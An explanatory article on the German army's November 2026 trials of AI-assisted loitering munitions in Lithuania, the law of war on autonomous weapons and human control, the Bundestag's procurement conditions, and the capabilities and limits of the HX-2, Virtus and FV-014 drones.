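# The German army's tests of AI-guided attack drones and the legal dispute over human control

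## Attack drones, autonomy and the law of war

In November 2026 the German army held its first tactical tests of loitering munitions, single-use attack drones that circle over an area, then dive onto a target and explode. Soldiers of Panzerbrigade 45, Germany's brigade in Lithuania, launched them at the Rūdninkai training area, as the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, reported in *Heer testet in Litauen Kamikazedrohnen* (2026). On 21 November a UN conference in Geneva agreed to keep discussing autonomous weapons until 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Three days later, media reports revealed a legal opinion by the German parliament's Research Services on how much control people must keep over such weapons. The defence journalist Wiegold (2026) discussed the opinion in *Bundestags-Studie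 zu autonomen Waffen*.

The tests, the conference and the opinion all concern who or what decides whether a weapon strikes, and what the law requires of that decision.

### What a loitering munition is

A loitering munition carries its warhead inside its own body, so it can strike only once, whereas a reusable armed drone such as the American Reaper fires missiles and flies home. It differs from a cruise missile mainly in how long it can wait before striking. A cruise missile normally flies to a target its crew chose before launch, while a loitering munition can first stay over the target area for a relatively long time, as Paul explains in *A variety of loitering munitions are available for the armed forces*. Loitering munitions date from the 1980s, and Drone Wars UK's *Small drones, big problem* places them between drones and cruise missiles, though closer to a smart missile than to an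 aircraft.

Loitering munitions are legally interesting because of the time they spend waiting. An army can launch one before anyone has seen a target, and a person or a machine then has to find a target, judge it and start the attack while the drone is in the air. The Bundeswehr says the drone flies to its area, circles there and shows targets to the operator. Drone Wars UK similarly says that a crew can program the drone to fly around a search area by itself and highlight possible targets, such as tanks. Some models can work without an operator, and Paul gives the Israeli Harop as an example.

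### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, a person steers the drone and chooses its target. A soldier watches the video from a small drone and flies it into a truck; if the radio link fails, nobody is flying it. An automated machine carries out a set task within a person's plan. An autopilot that takes a drone from one map point to the next is automated, and it does not affect who is attacked. Autonomy, in the sense that matters for the law, begins when the machine takes over the choice of target. Many warships carry rapid-fire guns against incoming missiles, with a mode in which the gun fires without an order when the radar detects an object that fits the pattern of a missile.

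Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British parliament, points out that different groups have used "automation" and "autonomy" to mean different things, partly to suit their own interests, and expects no universal definition of an autonomous weapon. Most working definitions nevertheless focus on the same critical functions of identifying, selecting and attacking a target. Under such definitions, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) ("Human control in the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems"), an opinion by the Bundestag's Research Services, reports a definition of this kind as the prevailing one. A UN expert group agreed on a similar description in September 2026, but it does not bind states.

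In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as a guardian of the law of war, describes how such a weapon works. A person activates the system, and its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or sound. The weapon strikes when the measurements match a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The profile doesn't identify a particular vehicle, so the user doesn't know in advance which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where.

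Under this definition, an autonomous weapon does not need AI. The ICRC counts a landmine, which explodes when a person or vehicle comes near it, as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. A drone that uses a lot of AI may still fall outside the definition, because autonomy in navigation, or in "locking on" to a target that a person has already chosen, is not enough to meet it.

Soldiers and lawyers often describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle from finding a target to striking it. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon can attack by itself but the person can step in and switch it off, which the ICRC calls supervisory control. A human is "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene after activation or nobody is watching. Humans supervise almost all autonomous weapons in use today in real time, according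 to the ICRC, and militaries use most of them only where there are no civilians.

### One drone, several labels

Imagine a drone with a camera, a radio link and software that recognises tanks. Its owner can set it up in at least these ways:

| Setting | What selects the target | Human role | Autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The software marks a tank on the screen. The operator confirms it, and the drone tracks that tank and dives. | The operator, on the software's suggestion | In the loop | No |
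| The drone attacks any tank it recognises unless the operator stops it within ten seconds. | The software, subject to a veto | On the loop | Yes |
| The drone searches a fixed area with its radio off and attacks the first tank it recognises. | The software | Out of the loop | Yes |

The airframe, the camera and the warhead are the same in every row. The difference could be a menu entry or a software update, and someone watching the drone dive could not tell which setting it was in. So it is often impossible to say whether a drone is an autonomous weapon without knowing how its users have configured it. Manufacturers do not always make this clear. Most of them describe the strike as under an operator's control, the ICRC (2023) noted on its blog, while some also hint that their drones could attack without an operator. Dahlmann (2023), a researcher at the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH,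 told a hearing that for this sort of reason regulation should deal with the human role in military decisions, not with technical specifications or numbers of drones.

The German drones currently have a human in the loop, at least while the link to the operator holds. Wiegold writes that software does much of the work of finding and assigning targets, and the operator only confirms or approves the steps. How meaningful that confirmation is depends on what the operator can see and how long they have to decide. An operator with a blurred picture and two seconds still counts as in the loop, just like one with a sharp picture and a minute to think. *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* (Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs, 2021) found fairly broad agreement among states that humans must keep a decisive role in killing, but no clarity on what this means in practice. It gave this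 lack of clarity as one reason why the international talks had stalled.

### Three duties and a tank beside a school

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It applies to all means of warfare, including AI, as the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* state. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class. The main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds Germany. It requires attackers to observe the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

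**Distinction** (Articles 48, 51 and 52) means that an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank normally qualifies because it is military by nature. The school is a civilian object, so the attacker may not aim at it. If the attacker isn't sure whether enemy troops have moved in, Article 52(3) requires a presumption that they have not.

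A tank is about the easiest target for software to judge. The ICRC contrasts it with utility trucks taken over by soldiers, which are military objectives only while the soldiers are using them. A weapon that identifies targets by shape could just as easily hit a similar truck full of fleeing civilians. People are harder still to judge, because a soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound becomes protected within seconds, and the gestures involved can be ambiguous even to a human. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons against people and limits other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, but states have not adopted one.

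**Proportionality** (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The Protocol gives no numerical formula for comparing the two. If two hundred children are in class and the tank has broken down and threatens nobody, it is hard to see how an attack that would bring down the classroom wall could be lawful. If it is night, the school is empty and the tank is firing on a bridge that the attacker's troops have to cross, a damaged wall would probably not be excessive. The two cases differ in who is in the building and how useful the tank is to the enemy at that hour. A target profile for tanks contains neither piece of information, and the camera might well record the same outline in both cases.

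The rule on **precautions** (Article 57) applies before and during the strike. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a tank, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible, given the military and humanitarian situation. Beside the school, this could mean waiting until the children have gone home, using a smaller warhead, or diving from the side away from the classrooms. It also means breaking off if a class walks out into the yard. In the ICRC's view, if a weapon that lets a human intervene is available and would spare civilians, the attacker may have to choose it over an autonomous one.

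Article 58, the subject of *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017), requires each side to keep civilians and military objectives apart as far as feasible, so the enemy may have broken the law by parking the tank there. The duties above still bind the attacker.

Suppose the attacker uses a drone in the third setting. An officer activates it at seven in the morning, when the only tank around is in an empty field. The tank drives off and stops at the school gate at a quarter to eight, where the drone finds it. The target is still a tank, so distinction may be satisfied, but nobody has weighed the expected harm to the children against the military advantage. In the ICRC's view, the attack began at activation, so at seven o'clock the officer had to be sure that every strike the drone might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it was active, would be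 lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. An officer can realistically be sure of this only if the area is small, the time is short and no civilians are present. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but a later starting point would not help the officer much, since no human is there to make the assessment after activation.

### Reviewing a new weapon

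Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use. They must ask, for instance, whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military objective, because a weapon that fails this test is indiscriminate by nature and unlawful in all circumstances. The ICRC argues that a weapon that uses machine learning can fail the test if its users cannot understand or predict what it will strike.

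A change that alters how a weapon functions calls for a new review. Such changes are rare for ordinary artillery but may be frequent for a drone whose targeting software is regularly updated. Moving from the first row of the table to the third would clearly be such a change. The article doesn't prescribe a procedure or oblige a state to publish the result, so outsiders usually have to trust that the review was thorough. A favourable review also doesn't settle whether a particular attack is lawful. The drone could be cleared for use against tanks in open country, while the officer would still have to decide at the time whether to attack the tank beside the school.

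### Why the duties fall on people

Article 57 addresses part of its list to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the ICRC's view, this reflects how the whole body of law works, because states are abstract entities that can follow rules only through the people who act for them, and those people remain accountable. The ICRC also objects to saying that an autonomous weapon "decides", since a human always makes the decision to launch it. According to *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law* (Monroy, 2026), the Research Services' opinion likewise treats the responsible humans, not the machine, as bound by the law.

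Some military lawyers read Article 57 as requiring an analysis without specifying who or what must perform it, so a future system might do the job as well as an officer, or better. According to the Bundestag opinion, supporters of autonomous weapons also point to their precision and speed and to fewer human errors. The central question is whether a machine can compute a judgement like "excessive". The ICRC thinks not, because the answer depends on context that can't be reduced to a formula. Even if a machine could do the weighing, a person would still have launched it and would have to answer for relying on it. It remains unsettled how much that person may leave to the machine, and Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, finds that the key phrase in the international debate, "relevant human control", is still not clearly defined.

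### Who decides in Germany

The defence ministry sets the policy on autonomy in weapons and runs procurement, and in peacetime the defence minister commands the armed forces. The ministry's criterion is context-dependent human control, meaning that the required human involvement varies with the situation. The army, a branch of the Bundeswehr, trains with the drones and would use them in war. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passes the defence budget, and its budget committee has to approve large arms contracts before the ministry can sign them. Parliament also authorises armed deployments, which is why the political foundation KAS calls the Bundeswehr a "parliamentary army". The Research Services have no such powers and write expert opinions for individual members. They wrote this one for Nicole Gohlke of the Left Party, Monroy reports, and according to a notice at the front of the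 document, such work does not express the parliament's view. The ministry does not have to follow the opinion, but Gohlke and other members can cite it when they question the government about the drones.

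## The purchase of the drones and the tests in Lithuania

For about a decade, German politicians argued over whether the Bundeswehr should have armed drones. The argument centred on the Heron TP, a large Israeli reconnaissance drone that flies home after each mission and can carry missiles. Opponents pointed to the American practice of killing suspected terrorists from the air, and worried that soldiers who risk nothing would shoot too readily. In December 2020 the Social Democrats (SPD), then the junior party in government, refused to approve weapons for the Heron TP.

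The next government, led by the SPD, changed course. In April 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its parties agreed to spend €152 million on 140 missiles for the Heron TP, according to Overt Defense's *German Government Agrees On Drone Munition Procurement* (2022). Sixty of the missiles were for training and eighty for operations. Karsten Klein, who sat on the budget committee for the liberal FDP, spoke of the government's responsibility towards its soldiers.

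A Heron TP crew watches the video and fires each missile itself, so the old dispute was about killing by remote control and had little to do with machines choosing targets. Loitering munitions, whose software proposes targets to the operator, came up later and were approved much faster. The defence ministry and the Bundeswehr made the basic decision to buy them less than two years before the November tests, according to Wiegold's *Bundeswehr testet taktischen Einsatz von Kamikaze-Drohnen an der NATO-Nordostflanke* (2026). Wiegold had reported on the plan in April 2025. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *German army starts testing kamikaze drones and AI targeting tool in Lithuania* (2026), also dates the decision to 2025, "after years of controversy".

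During the planning stage, the trade magazine Calibre Defence reported a budget of €150 million for an initial capability to cover an area of 100 by 100 kilometres. The article left open whether the army should buy only attack drones or a network in which reconnaissance drones find targets for attack drones to strike. The army has since tested such a network, and its first two orders for attack drones came to more than three times that budget.

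### What the budget committee approved

The Bundestag's budget committee voted on the two contracts on 25 February 2026. The agenda for that day, *Tagesordnung 30. Sitzung* (2026), lists them as items 10 and 11, both for the "series procurement" of medium-range loitering munitions. They came before the committee because each was worth more than €25 million. The paper for item 10 was restricted to official use, so the public had no ready access to the terms.

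Both drone purchases are framework contracts, which set the terms for several years while the ministry orders drones in instalments. One went to Helsing, a Munich start-up, for its HX-2, and the other to Stark Defence, a Berlin start-up, for its Virtus. The first instalment was worth €268 million for each company, according to Defense News (2026). Other outlets give €269 million or €270 million, apparently because of rounding.

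The number of drones is less certain. AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026) has "an unspecified number". The defence newsletter Großwald gives figures of 4,300 HX-2 and 2,200 Virtus, in *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. If those figures are right, the purchase looks like this:

| | Helsing HX-2 | Stark Virtus |
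| --- | --- | --- |
| First order | about €268 million | about €268 million |
| Drones in the first order | 4,300 | 2,200 |
| Average cost per drone | about €62,000 | about €122,000 |
| Spending ceiling without a new vote | €1 billion | €1 billion |
| Drones the ceiling would buy at that average | about 16,000 | about 8,200 |

The averages are rough, because the contracts may also pay for launchers, spare parts and training. But the scale has clearly grown since 2022. The missile purchase that followed a decade of argument gave the Bundeswehr eighty missiles for operations, while the first order of loitering munitions alone would give it 6,500 weapons. The ministry plans to buy tens of thousands in total, the German news agency dpa reported in *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026). Großwald puts the value of the framework at up to €4.4 billion.

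The arms company Rheinmetall, whose FV-014 drone did not take part in the November tests, became the third supplier in spring. Andreas Schwarz, the SPD's lead member on defence spending in the committee, had told Defense News in February that Rheinmetall would get the same spending plan as the other two because "we want to treat everybody equally". He said that with three manufacturers, parliament and the ministry could later spend more on whichever drones proved most capable. The ministry then asked the committee to approve the Rheinmetall purchase, Tassev wrote in the left-wing daily *junge Welt*, citing *Der Spiegel*. Wall reports in *Germany Boosts Loitering Munitions Funding* that the ministry announced parliament's approval on 15 April.

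### The conditions

The committee attached conditions to the money in a *Maßgabebeschluss*, a resolution that binds the ministry. The most important is a cap of €1 billion per contract, and the ministry needs a new vote for any order above that (Table.Media, *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits*, 2026).

Accounts of the ceiling differ. Defense News wrote that options could *add* €1 billion to each deal if the drones prove technologically mature and lawmakers agree. Großwald reports that parliament must vote again on every further order. The trade site DroneXL (2026) reports that the ministry needs fresh approval once the combined total passes €2 billion, which fits Table.Media's version, so that version is probably right. Under it, the ministry can order about €730 million more from each company without asking parliament again.

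The ministry also has to report to parliament on all future spending under the contracts, according to DroneXL. Defense News says lawmakers wanted these reports because of the way the drones are being tested. An army would normally finish testing a weapon before training soldiers on it, but the ministry decided to do both in parallel to save time. That raises the risk of buying something that does not work, especially when the technology is new. Because of this risk, the government can cancel a contract if the manufacturer fails the qualification tests.

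The ministry itself also wanted an innovation clause, which is meant to keep the drones up to date for years, according to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026).

As the four outlets describe them, these terms determine how many drones the ministry may buy and what happens if the drones fail, but none concerns autonomy. The outlets don't mention, for instance, any requirement that the ministry inform parliament before it enables a mode in which a drone picks its own target. Großwald calls the arrangement "control-by-instalment", in which parliament can veto the scale of the purchase. Members could use that veto to demand answers about autonomy before the next vote, but it doesn't oblige the ministry to give them.

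The innovation clause, which is meant to keep equipment modern, probably matters most for human control. Whether a drone counts as an autonomous weapon can depend on a software setting. If the clause covers targeting software, the drones of 2029 may be able to do things that those of February 2026 could not, under a contract parliament has already approved. Such an update would need a new Article 36 review, but not necessarily a new vote in parliament.

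The public argument before the vote was mostly about other issues, including Peter Thiel, the American investor who owns part of Stark. Jeanne Dillschneider, a Green member of parliament, said that Thiel openly rejected democracy and that the government could not explain how much influence he had at the company. According to Defense News, defence minister Boris Pistorius answered that Thiel owned less than 10 percent of Stark and had no access to its operations, and he and Schwarz were satisfied with Stark's written commitment to that effect.

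People also argued about whether the drones worked. Shortly before the vote, IMI, an anti-militarist research group in Tübingen, complained that this question had displaced a political debate about what it saw as an epochal break, since the Bundeswehr had never bought drones designed purely for attack. IMI opposes the purchase on principle, but its description of the debate fits the conditions, which deal with technical maturity and cost. Schwarz explained his party's change of mind by saying that "we have to adapt to the realities that exist in the world". He was referring to the war in Ukraine, where drones have made long stretches of the front impossible for soldiers to enter.

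### Trials before Lithuania

The army began testing before parliament released the money. In early December 2025 it tested a network of reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions at its combat training centre in the Altmark, a region west of Berlin. By late April 2026 it had run a second series, with more complex scenarios, at the Ohrdruf training area in Thuringia, the online military magazine Spartanat (2026) reported. The network hit stationary and moving targets, and the army also worked on operating principles and tactics. Spartanat called the results positive and said the project was on schedule to equip Panzerbrigade 45 in 2027.

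These results are weak evidence of how well soldiers can use the drones because, according to Wiegold, the manufacturers' employees controlled them in tests until November. Company engineers know the drones' quirks and are not cold, tired or under orders when they operate them.

Wiegold also mentions successful tests of both the HX-2 and the Virtus with live ammunition, which took place before the ministry announced the Lithuanian trial. He gives no date, location or number of hits, and the public knows almost nothing about these tests. The drones in Lithuania mostly carried no explosives, so evidence on whether the warheads go off when they should, and whether they destroy a tank, has to come from the live-fire tests.

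In spring 2026, the brigade held an earlier round of the exercise Freedom Shield in Lithuania. It was the first time the brigade had practised combat in the Baltic region, and soldiers trained in dense forest to fight with and against drones, according to the Bundeswehr's *Unter dem Surren der Kamikazedrohnen* ("Under the buzz of the kamikaze drones", 2026). Despite that title, the army dates the brigade's first use of loitering munitions at Rūdninkai to November. Linnemann (2026), in *Brigade 45 „Litauen“ testet Loitering Munition*, reported on 5 November that the brigade's commander, Brigadier General Christoph Huber, had already said his soldiers would test them.

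### The test at Rūdninkai

The second round, Freedom Shield II, was the largest German exercise in Lithuania so far. The tactical tests of loitering munitions began there on Sunday 22 November. Tactical tests examine whether a military unit can use the weapon in battle together with its tanks, reconnaissance and chain of command, unlike technical tests, which examine whether the weapon flies and hits its target.

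Panzerbrigade 45 had about 100 attack drones from Helsing and Stark for the exercise. Most carried plaster instead of explosive, so their weight and flight behaviour stayed roughly the same. The brigade also kept the flights short. Both models have a range of a little over 100 kilometres, but Rūdninkai is only about 20 kilometres from Belarus, Russia's ally, and a German attack drone straying across that border would have been a serious incident.

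Wiegold describes what visitors saw on the Sunday. Falke reconnaissance drones, made by the German company Quantum Systems, supplied the target data. The company has sold thousands of them to Ukraine under the name Vector. Soldiers launched the HX-2 and Virtus, which circled over the training area for a while, too high or too far away for anyone to see or hear them in the sleet. The drones then dived on battle tanks and infantry fighting vehicles that NATO's multinational battlegroup in Lithuania had provided to stand in for enemy vehicles. Wiegold writes that the drones destroyed them "for exercise purposes". Reuters, in a report in The Straits Times, also describes the munitions falling from the sky and hitting main battle tanks. Neither Reuters nor Wiegold gives a hit rate for the roughly 100 munitions.

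The main change was that soldiers who had been training on the two systems for about a year took over the controls from company employees and were responsible for using the drones tactically for the first time. Legally, a company employee who steers an attack in a war would be a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, and would lose protection from attack while doing so. An army will also want the people who bear the duties of Article 57 to be soldiers under military command.

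It is harder to say how much the soldiers decided. Wiegold writes that AI already played a part in detecting targets and assigning drones to them. Helsing told visitors that its software Clarity, which analyses sensor data and recommends action, had done this. So the chain ran from a Falke's camera through software to a soldier and then to the attack drone. A soldier is supposed to keep final control, but neither Wiegold nor Reuters describes what the soldier saw on the screen, how long they had to look at it, or whether anyone rejected a target that the software had proposed. If soldiers approved every proposal, the proposals may all have been good, or the soldiers may not have been checking them carefully.

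Huber said he had about 700 drones of all kinds for the exercise, up from about 300 in spring. About 100 of them were loitering munitions, and even without these the brigade had doubled its drones in about half a year. Huber told visitors that the old duel of tank against tank was over and that "the first contact is always unmanned".

The brigade is also preparing for drone attacks by an opponent. Its Leopard 2 tanks now carry cages that the troops devised themselves to protect the turrets from small drones. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the head of the army, said the army also urgently needed to build up its air defence.

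### What a test on a range can measure

The tests can show that soldiers, and not only engineers, can handle the drones, including launching them in bad weather, passing on data from another company's reconnaissance drone, and keeping track of several aircraft at once. They can show that a drone with the right weight flies to a known target on a range and hits it. They can also reveal practical problems that no laboratory test would find, such as a slow handover between two units. The Bundeswehr describes Freedom Shield II as a two-sided exercise, in which part of the force plays the enemy. This is better than using a row of parked targets, because an opposing force can move and hide.

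A hundred munitions of two types is a small sample. Even if fifty of each flew and all of them hit, the true failure rate could be as high as 6 per cent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, around 250 drones in an order of 4,300 HX-2 would miss or malfunction. A miss on an empty training area does little damage, but a drone with a live warhead that misses a tank in a village lands somewhere else in the village.

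The bigger gap is the choice of objects on the range. A test in which every vehicle is a target can measure how often the system finds targets, but not how often it mistakes something else for one. As an invented example, software might mark 98 per cent of tanks correctly but also mark 5 per cent of tractors as tanks. On a range with twenty tanks and no tractors, it would look nearly perfect. In a farming district with two tanks and a hundred tractors, it would mark about two tanks and five tractors, so most of its proposals would be wrong. The soldier at the screen would have to catch these errors, and a test without tractors gives no evidence of how well soldiers do that.

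A related problem is telling friend from enemy. A Bundeswehr photograph that Wiegold published shows a Virtus approaching a Leopard 2, the tank the brigade itself uses. This makes sense for an exercise, because the Germans have plenty of Leopards and few Russian tanks. But in a real battle the drone must not hit Leopards, and the two sides' tanks could be close together and covered with mud, camouflage nets and now cages.

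Testing how soldiers judge proportionality also requires civilians, or at least actors who play them. On a closed training area the expected civilian harm is roughly zero for every target, so an officer at Rūdninkai could approve each strike without having to weigh civilian harm. The army could fairly cheaply add civilian vehicles and role players to the exercise and record how often soldiers break off an attack. Reuters and Wiegold don't mention any such measures.

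Jamming is routine in Ukraine, and Wiegold writes that it remains unclear whether a human would keep final control in combat when the connection to the drone is disturbed. The short flights at Rūdninkai make this harder to judge, since a radio link is easier to hold over a few kilometres of friendly training area than over 100 kilometres of contested ground. A soldier under fire would also have less time and a worse picture than one operating the drone in a test while the head of the army and a group of politicians watch.

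It was sensible for the army to start with a simple test rather than with live warheads and crowds of role players. But the November hits are mainly evidence about flying and aiming, and provide little evidence about human control. The Research Services' opinion doesn't assess the tests either. The Research Services finished it on 6 November, more than two weeks before the demonstration, and it covers autonomous weapons in general.

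### Why members of parliament were there

Freuding flew members of the defence and budget committees to Lithuania, where they watched the Sunday demonstration through army binoculars. The committees had released the money in February and set conditions for further purchases, and Wiegold thinks the army obviously wanted to leave them in no doubt that the drones were useful. The ministry will need the budget committee's approval again to spend more than €1 billion with either company.

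The demonstration was partly a sales presentation, so it makes sense to discount it a little. An army that invites the people who control its budget will choose a scenario that is likely to work. The days of the exercise when no politicians were watching would be more informative, and the reporting duties let parliament ask about them. Members could ask for the number of launches, hits and failures, and how often a soldier overruled the software, although no reported condition requires the ministry to collect that last figure.

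The army is in a hurry because of Russia. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, NATO officials have warned that Russia could be able to attack the alliance on a large scale as early as 2029, while Moscow denies any such intention. Panzerbrigade 45 is supposed to have 5,000 soldiers by the end of 2027, and about 1,800 are already in Lithuania. Großwald expects the first regular deliveries of the drones in early 2027, subject to acceptance trials.

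Freuding doesn't intend to wait for the trials if war comes first. "If it kicked off tonight, we would use the stuff," he said after the demonstration, according to Wiegold, referring to a possible Russian attack on the Baltic states. His view matters beyond the army because he is due to become chief of defence, Germany's most senior soldier, in February 2027. His position is also reasonable, since a brigade under attack would be unlikely to hold back working weapons because they lacked a qualification certificate.

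The statement has legal consequences, though, because the Article 36 review has no exception for emergencies. The ministry would need to have already completed the review for both drones, in the configuration that the soldiers would use tonight. Wiegold doesn't report whether it has. The soldiers would also face an army that routinely jams radio links, and the demonstration did not establish how the drones behave under jamming.

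## HX-2, Virtus and FV-014: what the drones do by themselves

The three drones the Bundeswehr is buying are small battery-powered aircraft with a camera, a computer and a radio. Software flies them for most of an attack, and the makers say a person's main job after launch is to approve the target. Most public information about this comes from the companies that sell the drones, and soldiers and reporters have confirmed only parts of it.

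The HX-2 is the best documented of the three drones. Niklas Köhler, co-founder and co-head of Helsing, explained to journalists, step by step, how an attack works, in a briefing reproduced in UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*. For *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a reporter from the German broadcaster DW accompanied a Ukrainian crew flying the HX-2 near Pokrovsk.

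### From launch to impact

An HX-2 attack begins when another aircraft finds a target and the drone receives a report with the target's coordinates and a short description, such as "main battle tank in position". A soldier then gives the launch command, which is the most certain fact about the sequence. The HX-2 launches from a catapult and the Virtus takes off vertically. The defence publisher Janes reported that in July 2026 Rheinmetall launched its FV-014 from a moving truck.

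From then on the software flies the drone. Jammers can easily drown out satellite signals, so all three makers advertise drones that can navigate without them. The HX-2 has a downward-facing camera, and its computer continuously compares hundreds of terrain features with a stored digital map, according to Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*. Stark claims the Virtus is accurate to within one metre without satellites. Rheinmetall doesn't explain how the FV-014 navigates without them. Navigating by camera requires a view of the ground, and the flight that DW watched ended early because clouds had moved in and the pilot was having trouble navigating. It isn't clear whether that drone had map-matching software or, if it did, whether the software failed.

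Over the target area, the drone searches for the reported object for as long as its remaining flight time allows. The Virtus cruises at 120 km/h for up to an hour, so it has about ten minutes left after flying 100 kilometres and about 40 minutes left after flying 40. A trained image model checks the camera picture for objects it was trained to recognise. Köhler says the HX-2 locates the reported target independently, and the Ukrainian commander, call sign Black, told DW that it can identify targets by itself. For the Virtus and the FV-014, only the makers' own statements support this claim.

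The operator now sees the proposed target and has to confirm that it is the right one. Köhler and Black describe this step in the same way, so the evidence for it is fairly good, although Black speaks for a single crew. According to Janes, Helsing's ground station also lets a person take control of a drone and designate a target by hand, without waiting for a proposal.

Helsing describes the HX-2 as a weapon with an operator "on the loop", but a drone that waits for confirmation has a human "in the loop", the term Calibre Defence used for the HX-2 in July 2025. Calibre Defence also wrote that Helsing could technically let the AI decide whether to engage, but leaves that decision to humans for ethical reasons. If that is correct, only a software rule makes the drone wait for confirmation.

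The wording for the Virtus is even looser. Militarnyi's *German Company Stark Defence Presented Virtus Attack Drone, Already Operating at Front* says the operator "has the option of manual confirmation before impact". The word "option" may mean that the Virtus can also strike without confirmation, but it may equally come from a clumsy summary of a conversation at a trade fair. Rheinmetall's *Loitering Munition System FV-014* says the operator stays involved in the decision "at all times", but also advertises automated routines for everything from navigation to identifying, prioritising and engaging targets.

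Helsing and Rheinmetall both want one operator to control several drones. When it unveiled the HX-2, Helsing (2024) promised both swarms under a single operator and "full human control and oversight". The first promise makes the second harder to keep. If ten drones reach the area within the same minute and each proposes a target, the operator has six seconds per target.

After confirmation, the drone attacks by itself. Its software tracks the target and steers the dive. Köhler says the last three seconds decide whether it hits, which is about 180 metres at the HX-2's top speed of 220 km/h. Wind changes near the ground and the target may be moving, and the drone has to correct for both within milliseconds, so it makes sense to leave this part to a machine. Legally, it matters more whether the operator can still call off the dive, for instance because a civilian car has pulled up beside the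 tank. Rheinmetall says its operator can abort the mission if conditions change. Köhler's account of the HX-2 doesn't mention aborting after confirmation, and in any case an abort command needs a working radio link.

### The three drones compared

All weight, range, speed and payload figures in this table come from the makers, mostly through the trade press. "Maker only" marks software claims that no user or independent tester has publicly confirmed.

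| | HX-2 (Helsing) | Virtus (Stark) | FV-014 (Rheinmetall) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take-off weight | 12 kg | about 30 kg | about 20 kg |
| Range | up to 100 km | up to 100 km | up to 100 km; data link up to 60 km |
| Speed | up to 220 km/h in the dive | 120 km/h cruising, up to 250 km/h in the dive | no figure in the data sheet |
| Warhead | payload of up to 4 kg | 5 kg | about 5 kg |
| Recognition of targets | Finds and classifies objects; a Ukrainian commander confirms that it identifies targets | AI object recognition (maker only) | Automated identification and prioritisation (maker only) |
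| If the connection fails | Keeps tracking a chosen target (maker only); accounts differ on whether it can also find a new one | Keeps tracking during the final approach (maker only) | Continues with automated routines, not described further (maker only) |

Defense Update's *Loitering Munition Developments* gives the Virtus figures. Calibre Defence's *The OWE-V from Stark defence*, which uses an earlier name for the drone, describes how it behaves without a link. According to Janes, Rheinmetall has also given the weight of the FV-014's warhead as 4 kilograms, including the ignition device.

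The bottom row of the table matters most for human control and is the least certain. If the link breaks during the dive, after the operator has confirmed a tank, a drone that carries on attacks the object a person chose. This requires only tracking, which Helsing and Stark both advertise. If the link breaks while the drone is still searching, a drone that continues has to choose the target itself, and it then meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

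In December 2024, Janes wrote that an HX-2 without a link would still be able to search for, identify and engage targets. Janes seems to have inferred this from Helsing's claim that the drone was immune to electronic warfare, so the report is weak evidence that Helsing built such a mode. Monroy also reports that the HX-2 can recognise and engage targets after losing its connection, and that Stark designed the Virtus for autonomous operation. Calibre Defence's more detailed description mentions only tracking in the final phase. The HX-2 seems to have all the components it would need to attack without a link, but outsiders don't know whether the German version may combine them. Whether such an attack would be lawful depends on further conditions.

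The FV-014 has a range of 100 kilometres, but an operator near the launch site would lose contact with it at 60. Without a relay, the drone either can't attack targets beyond that distance or attacks them with nobody watching. A relay drone could keep the operator in contact. UNITED24 Media reported that the Virtus used a relay link to hit a training target at 40 kilometres in July 2025.

### How image recognition fails

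Automatic target recognition usually uses a neural network trained on many thousands of labelled pictures. For each new picture, the network draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label and a score, such as "tank, 0.87". The software shows the operator only boxes that score above a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but hides more real tanks. The score mainly reflects how closely the object resembles the training pictures and is not a reliable probability that the label is correct.

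The companies haven't published error rates for their models, but the general weaknesses of this technology are well known. One is the trade-off between detail and field of view. A hypothetical but ordinary camera might have a picture 1,920 pixels wide and a 40-degree field of view. From a kilometre away, it covers a strip about 730 metres wide, and a seven-metre tank appears as a smudge 18 pixels long. Zooming in to five degrees gives the tank about 150 pixels, enough for a decent identification, but narrows the strip to 87 metres. So the best setting for recognising the tank may be the worst for noticing people near it.

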